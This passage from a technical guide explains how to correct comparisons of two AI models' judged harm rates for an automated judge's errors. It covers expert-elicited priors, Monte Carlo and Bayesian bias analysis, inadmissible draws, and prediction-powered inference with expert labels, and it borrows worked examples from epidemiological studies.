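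The same mistake is easy to make with a judge of rare harms. If the judge flags 4% of a model's outputs, its false-positive rate on that model cannot exceed 4%, even if a published validation study reports a higher rate. A tester can check a prior against this limit without looking at the new results by using the judged harm rates of earlier models.

### Turning an expert's range into a distribution

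Asking experts for a distribution is called elicitation. Lash and colleagues give an example in which an expert believes that a false-positive rate lies between 0.05 and 0.20. Treating this as a 95% range and assuming a normal distribution on the logit scale, the analyst calculates:

- The logits of the two ends are −2.94 and −1.39.
- Their midpoint is −2.17, which corresponds to a median rate of about 0.10. The median is below 0.125, the ordinary midpoint of the range, because the logit scale stretches out small rates.
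- The ends are 1.56 apart. A 95% range spans 3.92 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is 1.56 / 3.92, or 0.40.

The probability attached to the range matters as much as its endpoints. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, asked for ranges that were twice as likely to contain the true value as to miss it, a probability of about 67%, because people judge moderate probabilities better than high ones. If the expert in the example had meant 0.05 to 0.20 as a 67% range, the standard deviation would be about 0.78, and the 95% range would run from 2.4% to 35%.

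Translating a range into an equivalent amount of data also helps. *Probabilistic bias analysis for exposure misclassification of household income by neighbourhood* gives formulas that convert a central value and a 95% range into a beta distribution. For a central value of 0.10 and a range of 0.05 to 0.20, the parameters are about 6 and 54. A tester would have roughly the same certainty after seeing the judge flag six of 60 outputs that experts had labelled harmless. An expert who has checked fewer of the judge's verdicts than that should probably give a wider range.

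To set a prior on differential error, the tester should ask experts directly about the difference between the models. *Unsafe Injection Is Associated with Higher HIV Testing after Bayesian Adjustment* used two experts' separate 95% intervals for a characteristic's frequency in each of two groups. Separate intervals don't show how the experts would revise one figure after learning the other. Turner and colleagues asked what apparent effect a bias might create if the treatment had no effect. In a model comparison, the tester would ask how much more or less often the judge would flag A's harmless outputs than B's if the two models were equally harmful. If an expert's 67% range runs from two-thirds as often to one and a half times as often, the standard deviation is about 0.4 on the log scale.

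### Which sources deserve the most trust

Expert labels on the outputs of A and B are the best source of information about differential error, because only they measure the difference between the two models directly. Lash and colleagues recommend spending a substantial part of a study's budget on such checks, even if the study has to be smaller. A prior is still needed. With 500 labelled harmless outputs per model and a false-positive rate of 2%, sampling error alone gives the estimated difference a standard deviation of about 0.45, which is no more precise than the starting prior's 0.4.

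Labels on other models come next. They show how strict the judge is in general, but they reveal how A and B differ only indirectly, through the variation among earlier models. Suppose experts labelled 400 harmless outputs from an earlier model, and the judge had flagged eight. The estimated false-positive rate is 2%, with a 95% range of about 1.0% to 3.9%. To apply it to A, the tester has to allow for the difference between the models by adding variances on the logit scale:

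standard deviation for A = √(0.36² + 0.40²) = 0.54.

The range widens to between 0.7% and 5.5%. Ten times as many labels on the earlier model would narrow it only to between 0.9% and 4.4%, because those labels cannot reduce the uncertainty about how A differs from that model.

Correcting without this widening can be less accurate than not correcting at all. When Li corrected new coding agents' results with error rates measured on their predecessors, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Those judges were weak, with a typical Youden's J of roughly 0.2 to 0.4, and the correction divides any mistake by J. With a harm judge whose J is 0.83, the correction would magnify mistakes far less but would not remove them.

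Published studies of judges are less direct evidence. They usually involve different prompts, a different definition of harm and often a sample chosen to be difficult. For instance, the MLCommons judge's published false-positive rate of 37.9% was more than twice the highest rate consistent with its own benchmark results. Such studies are more useful for estimating how much error rates vary between models than for estimating their level. Greenland warns against using another study's 95% confidence interval as a 95% prior interval, because it leaves out uncertainty about whether the result applies to the new evaluation. Treating it as an 80% interval instead multiplies the prior's standard deviation by about 1.5. The choice of 80% is a judgement, so the tester should try other percentages.

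Expert opinion alone is the weakest source of priors. Lash and colleagues warn that experts read selectively, overrate their own studies, understate their uncertainty and lean towards the answer they would like ("wish bias"). They advise analysts to read the literature themselves instead of relying on experts' summaries. Experts are most useful for identifying a mechanism, such as a style of refusal that the judge misclassifies, whose effect the tester can then estimate.

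### When the difference should not be centred on zero

Centring the prior for the difference on zero treats errors in either direction as equally likely. That is wrong if the tester knows of a reason why the judge would flag one model more. In *Traditional Dietary Pattern Increases Risk of Prostate Cancer in Argentina*, the researchers expected men with cancer to misremember their diets more than healthy men would, so they assumed a specificity between 0.70 and 0.90 for the men with cancer and between 0.75 and 1 for the healthy men. At the midpoints of these ranges, the false-positive rates are 20% and 12.5%, which gives an odds ratio of 1.75.

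A tester can often estimate the centre from the mechanism. Suppose that model A tends to explain in detail why a request is dangerous, and that the judge sometimes mistakes this for compliance. Long refusals make up 10% of A's harmless outputs and 2% of B's. In earlier tests, the judge flagged 10% of harmless long refusals but only 1% of other harmless outputs. The expected false-positive rates are then

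A: 0.10 × 10% + 0.90 × 1% = 1.90%

B: 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.18%.

The odds ratio is 1.62, so the tester would centre the difference on its logarithm, 0.48. The tester can count long refusals without the judge's verdicts on the new outputs, and so before seeing the results. The standard deviation should stay near 0.4, because other differences between the models are unknown. The 95% range for the odds ratio then runs from 0.74 to 3.5, which still includes values where the judge is harsher on B.

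Knowing that a mechanism exists does not always tell the tester its direction. In the infant-death study, Greenland centred his prior for the difference in accuracy on zero, even though bereavement probably affects mothers' recall, because extra real memories raise accuracy and false ones lower it. The tester should therefore consider a mechanism's effects on sensitivity and on the false-positive rate separately. A judge that is too quick to flag technical detail will probably flag more of A's detailed harmful outputs and more of its long refusals. A judge that is less reliable on long texts may miss harm in them and also raise false alarms.

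### What happens when the assumption is wrong

Two health studies used the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a large American survey, to measure how much error a wrong assumption causes. They compared corrected results with a better measurement.

Johnson and colleagues studied obesity and diabetes in 8,123 women who had reported their own height and weight before staff measured them. The odds ratio was 6.06 using measured obesity and 5.53, or 9% too low, using the women's own reports. The researchers then corrected the self-reports without using the measurements, taking error rates from five published studies instead. None reported separate error rates for women with diabetes, so the researchers tried four assumptions about how accuracy differed between women with and without diabetes.

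Every correction gave an odds ratio that was too high, with medians from 6.39 to 9.37. The best one assumed that women with diabetes reported more accurately, which was largely true, since their sensitivity was 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the others. The remaining assumptions, including equal error, gave results 26% to 55% too high, which was worse than making no correction. Drawing the error rates from distributions did not solve the problem, because the distributions were narrow and centred on the wrong values.

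Even so, none of the intervals included an odds ratio of 1, so the researchers would have correctly concluded that there was an association. A true odds ratio of 6 can still be detected when the correction is substantially wrong, but a much smaller error could hide a 2-point harm gap.

*Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* (Ghoreishi, Kurth and colleagues, 2026) examines a rarer characteristic, so it is closer to a test for rare harms. Only 2.2% of the 11,180 participants called themselves vegetarian, and 68% of those reported eating meat, poultry or fish when asked to list everything they had consumed on one or two particular days. With these food records as the reference, self-report had a sensitivity of 32% and a specificity of 98%. Most of the positive answers were false despite the high specificity, and many of a judge's flags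 can be false for the same reason when harm is rare.

The table shows the adjusted odds ratios for four health outcomes.

| Outcome | Self-report, uncorrected | Corrected, assuming equal error | Corrected, allowing differential error | Food records (reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low bone density | 1.11 | 2.16 | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| High cholesterol | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Depression | 0.76 | 1.09 | 1.49 | 1.14 |
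| Poor bowel health | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.08 | 0.91 |

For three of the four outcomes, correcting under the assumption of equal error gave a result further from the reference than the uncorrected one. For bone density, it also produced a false finding, since the interval (1.06 to 4.94) excluded 1. Allowing differential error gave a much better estimate, 1.33 (interval 0.45 to 3.54).

This success owes more to the data than to skill in choosing priors. Ghoreishi and colleagues had food records for everyone in the analysis, so they could measure the error rates separately for people with and without each condition. A tester comparing two models cannot do that without expert labels on both. Food records covering a day or two are also an imperfect guide to who is vegetarian. When the researchers added a correlation of 0.8 between the error rates, the intervals narrowed but the estimates stayed about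 the same. Correlation affects how certain the result looks, but it cannot correct a prior centred on the wrong value.

Both studies give a tester without labels reason not to fix the difference at zero. A prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.4 keeps equal error as the best guess but allows for a difference. This prior would not have fully corrected the obesity study's result, because the borrowed sensitivity for women without diabetes was itself too high.

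### Can a tester choose priors to get the wanted answer?

A sceptical reader may object that this gives the tester too much freedom. A developer who wants to release A could centre the prior for the difference on 0.7 and attribute most of the gap to the judge. A competitor could set the prior's standard deviation at 0.1 and leave the gap intact. The nine results of Pakzad and colleagues show how far choices that seem defensible can move an estimate.

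Greenland accepts that priors contain arbitrary elements, but replies that an analysis without them is no more neutral. Reporting the judged gap with an ordinary confidence interval amounts to using an extreme prior, one that gives 100% probability to the judge making no errors. Applying the same error rates to both models is also an extreme prior, because it gives 100% probability to there being no difference between their error rates. This answers the objection that bias analysis introduces subjectivity, but it does not prevent analysts from abusing their freedom to choose priors.

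Fixing the priors before the judge runs prevents the tester from choosing them to get a preferred result after seeing the judge's verdicts. The tester writes down each distribution, the evidence for it and the alternatives considered, and records any later change with a reason. Outsiders should be able to check this record. Li committed a study plan to a private repository before sending the main requests to the judges, and acknowledged that this offers weaker assurance than a public or independently dated record. A developer could instead deposit the plan with an outside evaluator. Even an early plan can be slanted if the developer already expects model A to look worse.

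The tester can therefore also report results under priors that favour opposite conclusions. In the running example, the claim being tested is that A is more harmful than B.

| Prior for the difference in false-positive rates | Centre | Standard deviation | 95% range for the odds ratio | Probability that A's odds are at least double B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to the claim | 0 | 0.2 | 0.68 to 1.48 | 0.03% |
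| Starting prior | 0 | 0.4 | 0.46 to 2.19 | 4% |
| Sceptical of the claim | 0.48 | 0.4 | 0.74 to 3.5 | 30% |

If the conclusion holds under both the favourable and the sceptical prior, the choice between them does not matter. Otherwise, readers can see what they would have to believe about the judge to accept the claim. Greenland would ideally let readers enter their own priors in a spreadsheet and repeat the calculation. For a model comparison, they would need only the counts of outputs and flags, so the developer would not have to publish any harmful text.

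The favourable and sceptical priors should preferably come from people who hold those views. The tester could ask A's developer, a competitor and an independent evaluator for ranges, using the procedure of Turner and colleagues. In that procedure, the assessors first agreed on the facts by completing a shared checklist of possible biases, and then each marked ranges alone so that nobody could dominate the group. Turner and colleagues also recommend keeping assessors unaware of the results where possible. They served as the four assessors themselves, their opinions varied "but not dramatically so", and they published each assessor's correction alongside a pooled one. When assessors have opposed interests, the separate results matter more than the pooled one, because an average of two slanted priors may not match anyone's honest view.

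None of these safeguards makes a prior accurate. Johnson and colleagues tried four assumptions in the obesity study, and all four gave estimates that were too high. People with opposed interests can also share a mistaken belief about the judge, particularly if they have all read the same few validation studies.

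## How does the probabilistic analysis work, step by step?

After writing down the priors, the tester can run a Monte Carlo simulation. The spread of the corrected gaps it produces shows how uncertain the true gap is, given the tester's beliefs about the judge and the number of outputs in the test.

### The algorithm

1. Draw a sensitivity and a false-positive rate for each model from the joint prior, so that the two models' rates are as closely correlated as the prior says.
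2. Reject the whole draw if any part of it is impossible. A false-positive rate above a model's judged rate implies a negative number of harmful outputs. A sensitivity below the judged rate implies that more than 100% of the outputs are harmful.
3. Correct each judged rate: subtract the false-positive rate and divide by Youden's J.
4. Add sampling error. For each model, draw a number from a normal distribution centred on zero, whose standard deviation is the standard error of the judged rate divided by J, and add it to the corrected rate.
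5. Record the gap (A's rate minus B's) and the ratio (A's rate divided by B's).
6. Repeat until there are, say, 100,000 accepted draws.
7. Report the median, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, and the share of draws in which the gap is above zero.

Suppose one draw gives a sensitivity of 0.85 on both models and false-positive rates of 3.0% on A and 2.2% on B. The corrected rates are (0.06 − 0.03) / 0.82, or 3.7%, and (0.04 − 0.022) / 0.828, or 2.2%. If the random errors in step 4 are −0.4 points for A and +0.3 for B, the computer records a gap of 0.8 points and a ratio of 1.3 for this draw.

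Columbia Public Health lists three results that this analysis should produce: the original estimate with its confidence interval, the estimate corrected for systematic error alone, and the estimate that includes both systematic and random error. To get the second, the tester saves the gap after step 3 as well as after step 4. The tester can then compare the second and third to see whether more outputs or better information about the judge would narrow the interval more.

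The same guide describes a more detailed version that relabels individual outputs. With a sensitivity of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 2%, an output from A that the judge flagged has a 68% chance of being harmful, and one that it passed has a 0.8% chance. The computer randomly relabels each output according to those chances and calculates the gap from the new labels. This takes longer, but the tester can adjust for features of individual outputs, such as the type of prompt. Fox and colleagues supply code for both versions.

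### Resampling shared prompts as pairs

Step 4 treats the two models' sampling errors as independent, which is wrong if both models answered the same prompts. The tester should then resample prompts, as Fiedler does, keeping both verdicts on each prompt together. Greenland describes resampling the data in every cycle as an alternative to adding a normal error. The sampling error then enters before the correction:

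```
repeat until 100,000 draws are accepted:
    rows = 2,000 prompts drawn with replacement, each with both verdicts
    pA, pB = share of rows in which the judge flagged A, and B
    sA, sB, fA, fB = one joint draw of sensitivities and false-positive rates
    if fA >= pA or fB >= pB or sA <= pA or sB <= pB:
        count the draw as inadmissible and start again
    hA = (pA - fA) / (sA - fA)
    hB = (pB - fB) / (sB - fB)
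    save hA - hB and hA / hB
```

Drawing the prompts for A and B separately would lose the pairing. For the same reason, if the test includes several replies to each prompt, the tester should resample each prompt together with all its replies.

Greenland warns that resampling may need complicated adjustments when counts are small. Counts of 80 and 120 flags are large enough to avoid this problem. But if harms were as rare as in OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5, at a few per 10,000 replies, many resamples of 2,000 prompts would contain no flags.

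### The running example

Suppose experts have labelled 200 outputs from other models as harmless, and the judge flagged four of them. With a flat prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, these labels give a beta(5, 197) distribution for the false-positive rate. Its mean is 5/202, or 2.48%, and its standard deviation is 1.09 percentage points. The tester uses this distribution and a fixed sensitivity of 0.85 for both A and B.

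To draw two correlated rates, the computer draws two standard normal numbers with the chosen correlation, converts each to a percentile, and looks up that percentile in the beta distribution. But a normal approximation, which needs only a calculator, comes close to the simulated answer:

- The difference between the two false-positive rates has a standard deviation of 1.09 × √(2 × (1 − correlation)). That is 1.54 points if the rates are independent and 0.69 if their correlation is 0.8.
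- Only harmless outputs, about 97% of the total, can attract false flags. The difference therefore moves the judged gap by 1.50 or 0.67 points.
- Sampling error adds 0.69 points. Combining the variances gives a total standard deviation of 1.65 points for independent rates and 0.96 for correlated ones.
- The judged gap of 2.0 points is 1.21 or 2.08 of these standard deviations above zero, so the probability that A is truly worse is about 0.89 or 0.98.

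If the tester also expects the judge to over-flag A by one point, that bias accounts for about 0.97 points of the judged gap. The remaining 1.03 points are 1.07 standard deviations above zero, so the probability that the true gap is above zero falls to 0.86.

| Assumption about the false-positive rates | Central corrected gap | Approximate 95% interval | Probability that A is worse | Same, with shared prompts |
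|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical for A and B | 2.4 points | 0.8 to 4.1 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| Correlation 0.8 | 2.4 points | 0.1 to 4.7 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Correlation 0.8, one point higher on A | 1.2 points | −1.0 to 3.5 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Independent | 2.4 points | −1.5 to 6.3 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The last column assumes the overlap in flags described earlier, with both replies flagged on 60 prompts. All these figures are approximations that use a symmetric normal curve in place of the skewed beta distribution and ignore rejected draws. A simulation would give a shorter upper tail in the bottom row, for instance, because B's harm rate cannot fall below zero.

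The four rows use the same verdicts and 200 labels. They differ only in what the tester assumes about how the judge's errors on A relate to its errors on B. The labels provide no evidence about this relationship because they come from other models. Moving from a correlation of 0.8 to independence raises the chance that A is not worse from about 2% to 11%. A one-point shift in the centre raises that chance slightly more, and no amount of testing removes this effect. With ten times as many outputs from each model, the probability in the bottom row would rise only from 0.89 to 0.91.

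### Inadmissible draws

About 9% of draws from the beta(5, 197) distribution are above B's judged rate of 4%, which makes them inadmissible. Only 0.6% are above A's judged rate of 6%.

Inadmissible draws are common for rare harms because the false-positive rate can't exceed the judged rate, which is low when the harm is rare. The table keeps the same prior and varies the judged rate.

| Judged harm rate | Inadmissible draws | Mean false-positive rate among the remaining draws |
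|---|---|---|
| 10% | under 0.01% | 2.48% |
| 6% | 0.6% | 2.45% |
| 4% | 9% | 2.24% |
| 3% | 28% | 1.94% |
| 2% | 62% | 1.45% |

Discarding these draws changes the prior, as the last column shows. The tester began with identical distributions for A and B. If the rates are independent, the discards lower the mean for B to 2.24%, while the mean for A stays near 2.45%. The analysis then assumes that the judge over-flags A by about 0.2 percentage points more than B, an assumption nobody chose. Correlated draws reduce the problem because a draw with a high rate for B usually has a high rate for A too, so discarding it removes both. The computer must reject the whole draw, since redrawing only B's rate would break the correlation.

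In the running example, B's corrected rate is negative in the rejected draws, so A would have come out worse in nearly all of them. Discarding them therefore lowers the probability that A is worse, but by less than a percentage point.

The ratio of harm rates is much less stable than the gap between them. An admissible draw of 3.9% for B's false-positive rate leaves B with a true harm rate of only 0.12%. If A's false-positive rate is 2.48%, the ratio is then about 35. A few such draws can make the upper end of the ratio's interval absurdly large, while the gap stays between 4 and 5 points.

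*Basic Sensitivity Analysis of Epidemiological Results* (Haine, 2024), the manual for an earlier version of the R package episensr, describes an option that sets negative counts to zero instead of discarding the draws that produce them. Here, that would make B's harm rate exactly zero and the ratio infinite in 9% of draws. The manual also mentions a resampling function that ignores impossible results without reporting them, which is worse because the user never learns how many there were.

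A share of 9% is not alarming, because it means only that B's judged rate lies 1.4 standard deviations above the prior's mean and that the verdicts have ruled out the tail beyond it. A share of 62% means that the prior and the verdicts conflict. The simulation then relies on values that the tester had considered unlikely, as happened in the study of alcohol and breast cancer by Pakzad and colleagues. The usual reason is that the labelled outputs were harder to judge than those in the test. The tester should find the cause, record any change to the prior, and report the results before and after the change.

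After the tester excludes impossible values, some of the remaining ones may still be implausible. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* (Halil, Sitnikov and colleagues, 2026) evaluated software that looks for strokes on brain scans and allowed for mistakes in the reference diagnoses. Its corrected estimates were stable across all the error rates consistent with its data. In the running example, however, the possible false-positive rates include 5% on A and 1% on B, which would make B the more harmful model, so the tester still needs a prior.

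### How a full Bayesian analysis differs

A Monte Carlo bias analysis draws error rates from the prior and does not revise it except to discard impossible values. A full Bayesian analysis also assigns priors to the true harm rates and uses the verdicts to update all the unknowns together.

*Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* sets out a statistical model with the same structure as a comparison of two language models. Vaccinated and unvaccinated people take an imperfect test. As with a judge's verdicts, there are more unknowns than observed rates, even if the test is equally accurate in both groups, so the model is useful in practice only with prior information about the test.

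The two methods often give similar results. MacLehose and Gustafson (2012), in *Is Probabilistic Bias Analysis Approximately Bayesian?*, compared them for case-control studies with misclassified exposures. They found that the results can differ substantially, but that when they do, the priors are often unrealistic and the problem is fairly easy to detect. Otherwise, the methods performed about equally well. *Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States* relies on this finding. The researchers expected their data to reveal little about the bias parameters, so they chose the Monte Carlo method, which they considered more transparent and less dependent on strong assumptions.

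Greenland warns that the simulation interval no longer matches the Bayesian one well when the priors give inadmissible draws more than a negligible probability, whether or not the analyst discards those draws. *Applying quantitative bias analysis to estimate the plausible effects of selection bias* gives one reason, which is that the Monte Carlo method treats the observed data as fixed and so can rule out values that a Bayesian analysis would allow. For example, if exactly 4% of B's outputs are flagged, its false-positive rate cannot be 4.2%. But the 80 flags are a sample, and the judge might flag 4.5% over many more outputs, which would make 4.2% possible. Resampling the prompts before checking each draw makes the limit less strict in a similar way.

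The other difference concerns what the tester believes about the models themselves. Step 3 accepts whatever harm rates the correction produces, which amounts to treating a true gap of 20 points as no less likely in advance than a gap of one. Suppose instead that past pairs of models from these developers had true harm gaps centred on zero with a standard deviation of one point. The judged gap of 2.0 points now has three possible sources, and a Bayesian analysis divides it among them in proportion to their variances, measured in squared points of judged gap:

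- a true difference in harm: (0.825 × 1)², or 0.68, where 0.825 is J
- differential error, with a correlation of 0.8: 0.67², or 0.45
- sampling error: 0.69², or 0.47

The total is 1.60, so a true difference accounts for 0.68 / 1.60, or 42%, of the judged gap. That share is about 0.85 points, and dividing it by J gives a true gap of 1.0 point. The probability that A is worse falls from 0.98 to 0.91.

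The verdicts also change the tester's estimate of the judge's bias. Before the test, the expected difference between the judge's false-positive rates on A and B was zero. Afterwards it is about 0.6 points, because a large judged gap is more likely if the judge over-flags A. A Monte Carlo analysis cannot make this update. Greenland notes that Monte Carlo analysis does not extend easily to cases where every parameter has a prior, whereas Bayesian computation handles them easily.

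Even with verdicts on unlimited outputs, the Bayesian estimate of the true gap in this example would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. Sampling error would vanish, but the division of the observed gap between true harm and differential error would still depend on the two priors.

A tester with no firm view about the true gap can use the simpler method. A tester who believes the models are probably similar should use the Bayesian model, or at least this hand calculation, because the simpler method will overstate the case against A.

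### Checking the calculation

Lash and colleagues recommend running diagnostics to confirm that the results match the intended model, and publishing the code so that others can find mistakes. Three cases from the running example have known answers and can be used to check the program. With perfect sensitivity and no false positives, the program should return the judged gap of 2.0 points and its interval of 0.7 to 3.3. With a sensitivity of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 2% on both models, it should return 2.4 points. If the false-positive rate on A is then fixed at 4.05%, the gap should be close to zero, and A should be worse in about half of the draws.

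The number of draws also affects the precision of the result. With 1,000 draws, the default in the episensr manual, a reported probability of 0.89 could be off by about 0.02 in either direction from simulation noise alone. With 100,000, that error shrinks to about 0.002. Rerunning the program with a different random seed is a quick way to check how much the result varies.

The tester should also plot the accepted draws beside the prior to see how the rejections changed the distribution, and check the correlation between the accepted rates. A mistake at this step is easy to miss because the program still produces a reasonable-looking interval.

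None of these checks can detect a bad assumption. Lash and colleagues therefore advise a sensitivity analysis of the bias analysis itself, which means changing the assumptions and repeating the calculation. Replacing the beta distributions with the three priors from the previous section gives a probability that A is worse of about 0.99 under the prior favourable to that claim, 0.96 under the starting prior and 0.83 under the sceptical one. Letting sensitivity differ between the models matters much less, because only about 3% of outputs are harmful. If the difference has a standard deviation of five points, the original probability stays at 0.98.

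### Software

Of the 17 tools that Gerlach-Wood and colleagues reviewed, five perform probabilistic analyses. Only two of those, episensr and the web tool apisensr, can correct for misclassified outcomes, such as a judge's wrong verdicts. The one Bayesian tool, BayesSenMC, handles only misclassified exposures, so a tester who wants the full Bayesian model has to write it in a general-purpose statistical language.

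*Basic Sensitivity Analysis of Epidemiological Results* (2025) lists version 2.1.0 of episensr, from November 2025. A tester enters the four counts (120 and 1,880 for A, 80 and 1,920 for B), specifies outcome misclassification, and gives a distribution for each sensitivity and specificity. The package also accepts a correlation between the two sensitivities and another between the two specificities. It reports relative risks and odds ratios, so the tester has to calculate the gap from the saved draws. It takes only total counts, so it cannot keep shared prompts paired. Results may also differ between versions because version 2 changed how the package adds random error. For a model comparison, the short program above is probably the better choice, with episensr as a check on it.

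Analysts using ready-made software can still choose a convenient assumption. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* used episensr with 20,000 draws and added a tipping-point calculation, which is a good combination. But the researchers fixed specificity at exactly 1, arguing that doctors rarely record a stress disorder that a patient does not have. The same choice for a judge of rare harms would set its false-positive rate to zero on both models, so the analysis would leave out the main threat to the comparison.

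### How well does the correction perform on real data?

Members of Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI), a network that studies health records, ran the largest test of this kind of correction. Their paper, *Quantitative bias analysis for outcome phenotype error correction in comparative effect estimation* (Weaver, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), compared stroke rates among people taking different blood-pressure drugs in five American databases. The rules used to identify strokes from the records were sometimes wrong, as a judge is. They found only 38% to 62% of strokes in the databases as a whole, and their false-positive rates ranged from 0.06% to 1%.

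Weaver and colleagues used fixed error rates, not distributions, so they tested only step 3 of the algorithm. When they matched similar patients and applied the same error rates to both drugs, the odds ratios changed little, by about 2% on average in one comparison and less than 1% in the other. Using separate error rates for each drug had far larger effects. In the unmatched data over two years, this correction produced negative counts in one of the five databases for the first pair of drugs and in two of the five for the second. Where it worked for the second pair, the odds ratio roughly doubled on average and nearly tripled in one database.

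They also applied the correction to 12,000 invented tables covering outcomes that affected between one person in 10 and one in 100,000. Between 16.5% and 95% of the combinations of sensitivity and specificity gave possible results, depending on how common the outcome was and how strong the association was. The share fell as the association grew stronger, because the group with fewer cases then has a lower observed rate and can contain fewer false positives. Some results were possible but absurd, such as an odds ratio that rose from 4 to 198.8. For outcomes rarer than one in 1,000, only specificity affected the correction.

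These percentages describe the grid, not the failure rate of real studies, because Weaver and colleagues chose which specificities to include. A more basic limit is that "bias correction" here means the change from the uncorrected odds ratio to the corrected one. Nobody knew the true values, so a large change could be an improvement or a mistake.

One of their examples suggests how such a mistake could arise. In a database of Medicaid patients, the odds ratio for one pair of drugs was 1.18 after matching. Using error rates measured in the whole database raised it to 1.23, and using separate rates for each drug raised it to 1.38. Weaver and colleagues attribute the second rise to small differences in specificity between the drugs. But the false-positive rates for the two drugs were almost equal, at 0.96% and 0.93%, and both were more than three times the 0.28% measured in the whole database.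 If both drugs had had a false-positive rate of 0.95% and equal sensitivity, the odds ratio would have been even higher, about 1.6.

The level of the false-positive rate has the same effect on a ratio of harm rates. In the running example, raising the false-positive rate for both models from 2% to 3.5% increases the ratio from 2 to 5, while the gap grows only from 2.4 to 2.5 points. A tester who takes error rates from outputs unlike those of A and B can therefore get the ratio badly wrong, even if the judge's error rates are the same for both models.

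## When should expert labels replace assumptions about the judge?

Because the outputs still exist, the tester can show them to experts and measure the judge's errors on A and B instead of assuming them. A sceptic may therefore find the modelling unnecessary, and Greenland largely agrees. He writes that the only way to get beyond analyses based on priors is to collect data that pin down an unknown bias parameter.

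Expert labels are better evidence than priors, but the tester still has to decide which outputs to label and how to combine the labels with the judge's verdicts. One popular way of combining them reintroduces the assumption that the judge's error rates are equal.

### Ways to use the labels

In the simplest method, experts label a random sample of each model's outputs, and the tester compares the two harm rates. This needs no assumption about the judge, but it wastes the judge's verdicts on outputs the experts didn't label.

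Another method is the Rogan–Gladen correction, with the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate measured separately for each model on expert-labelled outputs. This allows for any differential error, because the rates aren't assumed to be the same for both models.

Prediction-powered inference doesn't use the judge's error rates. The tester subtracts the experts' harmful rate from the judge's on the labelled sample, then subtracts that difference from the judge's rate on all outputs. Suppose experts label 500 random outputs from each model in the running example. Among A's 500, the judge flags 30 and the experts find 24 harmful, so the judge overstates A's rate by 6 / 500, or 1.2 percentage points. A's estimate is 6.0 − 1.2, or 4.8%. Among B's 500, the judge flags 20 and the experts find 12, so B's estimate is 4.0 − 1.6, or 2.4%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference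 for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this estimate is unbiased for any sample size if the experts label a random sample of outputs. This holds even if the judge is harsher on one model, whatever the reason, because each model's correction comes from its own outputs.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts a weight. A weight of 0 uses the expert labels alone, and a weight of 1 gives the calculation above. The best weight depends on how closely the verdicts follow the experts' labels. In this example it is about 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B.

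The remaining method needs the least labelling. The tester measures the judge's error rates once, on labelled outputs from some other model, and uses them to correct the results for both A and B. As Lee and colleagues point out, this method remains valid when the labelled outputs contain more or less harm than the new ones, whereas prediction-powered inference does not. But the reused error rates must be correct for both new models.

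The table compares the methods in the running example, assuming independent samples. Every row but the last uses the variance formulas of Chen and colleagues and assumes 500 labelled outputs per model. The last row uses Fiedler's and assumes 500 labelled outputs from another model.

| Method | What it assumes about differential error | 95% interval for the true gap |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | Nothing | ±2.3 points |
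| Correction with each model's own labels | Nothing | ±3.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, weight 1 | Nothing | ±2.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | Nothing | ±1.8 points |
| Correction with shared labels | There is none | ±1.7 points |

A tester who chose the method with the narrowest interval would be choosing the only one that assumes the problem does not exist.

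Correcting the judge's verdicts with each model's own labels does worse than ignoring the judge and using the labels alone. The correction uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, then divides the uncertainty in those estimates by Youden's J. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than this correction in large samples. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction would beat expert labels alone if verdicts were free and unlimited. None of the seven judges they tested met this condition on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot replies, although one judge did on an easier benchmark. The judge in the running example meets the condition for A but not for B, which has a lower harm rate.

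Collecting more verdicts from the judge cannot make up for having too few expert labels. *Decision-theoretic recruitment and validation planning for depression surveys* plans a survey for a condition that affects about 2.7% of people. With the validation sample it considers, the 95% interval could not be narrower than ±2.9 points, however many people took the survey. Uncertainty about specificity accounted for 97% of the variance that came from the test's accuracy.

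### How much work does the judge save?

If experts have to label both models' outputs anyway, the judge may save them little effort. In Li's simulated audits of coding agents, reference labels alone on 80 tasks gave an interval 14.9 points wide. Adding the judge's verdicts through PPI++ narrowed it by about 5%, to 14.2 points. Fixing the weight on the verdicts at 1 widened the interval to 19.8 points. For agents that completed tasks on websites, the reduction was larger, at 13%.

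Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the comparison depends on the few tasks where they differ. Li's judges were poor at identifying those tasks. The correlation between judged and true differences was typically 0.21, compared with 0.31 between the judges' verdicts and the outcomes for a single agent.

The better the judge, the fewer expert labels are needed. In the running example, the best weight narrows the interval by about a fifth compared with expert labels alone, as much as raising the number of labelled outputs from 500 to about 800 per model would. The judge is a useful supplement to expert labels but far from a replacement for them.

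Li suggests 40 labelled tasks as a rough minimum for planning an audit, but that is too few when harms are rare. Forty random outputs would contain about two harmful ones from A and one from B, which is not enough for the usual interval formulas to work.

### Why borrowed error rates can make matters worse

Correcting both models with the same error rates amounts to dividing the judged gap by J. As the tipping-point analysis showed, this removes the shrinkage but enlarges any differential error. Li's formula for the error that remains is

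error in the corrected gap = differential error in the judged gap / J,

where J comes from the model that supplied the labels.

Suppose the judge's false-positive rate is really 3% on A and 2% on B, with a sensitivity of 0.85 on both. The true gap is then 1.25 points, so the judged gap of 2.0 points is 0.75 too high. Correcting both models with B's error rates gives 2.41 points, which is 1.16 too high. The false flags on A had widened the judged gap and the judge's misses had narrowed it, so the two errors partly offset each other. The correction makes the estimate worse because it removes only the error from the misses.

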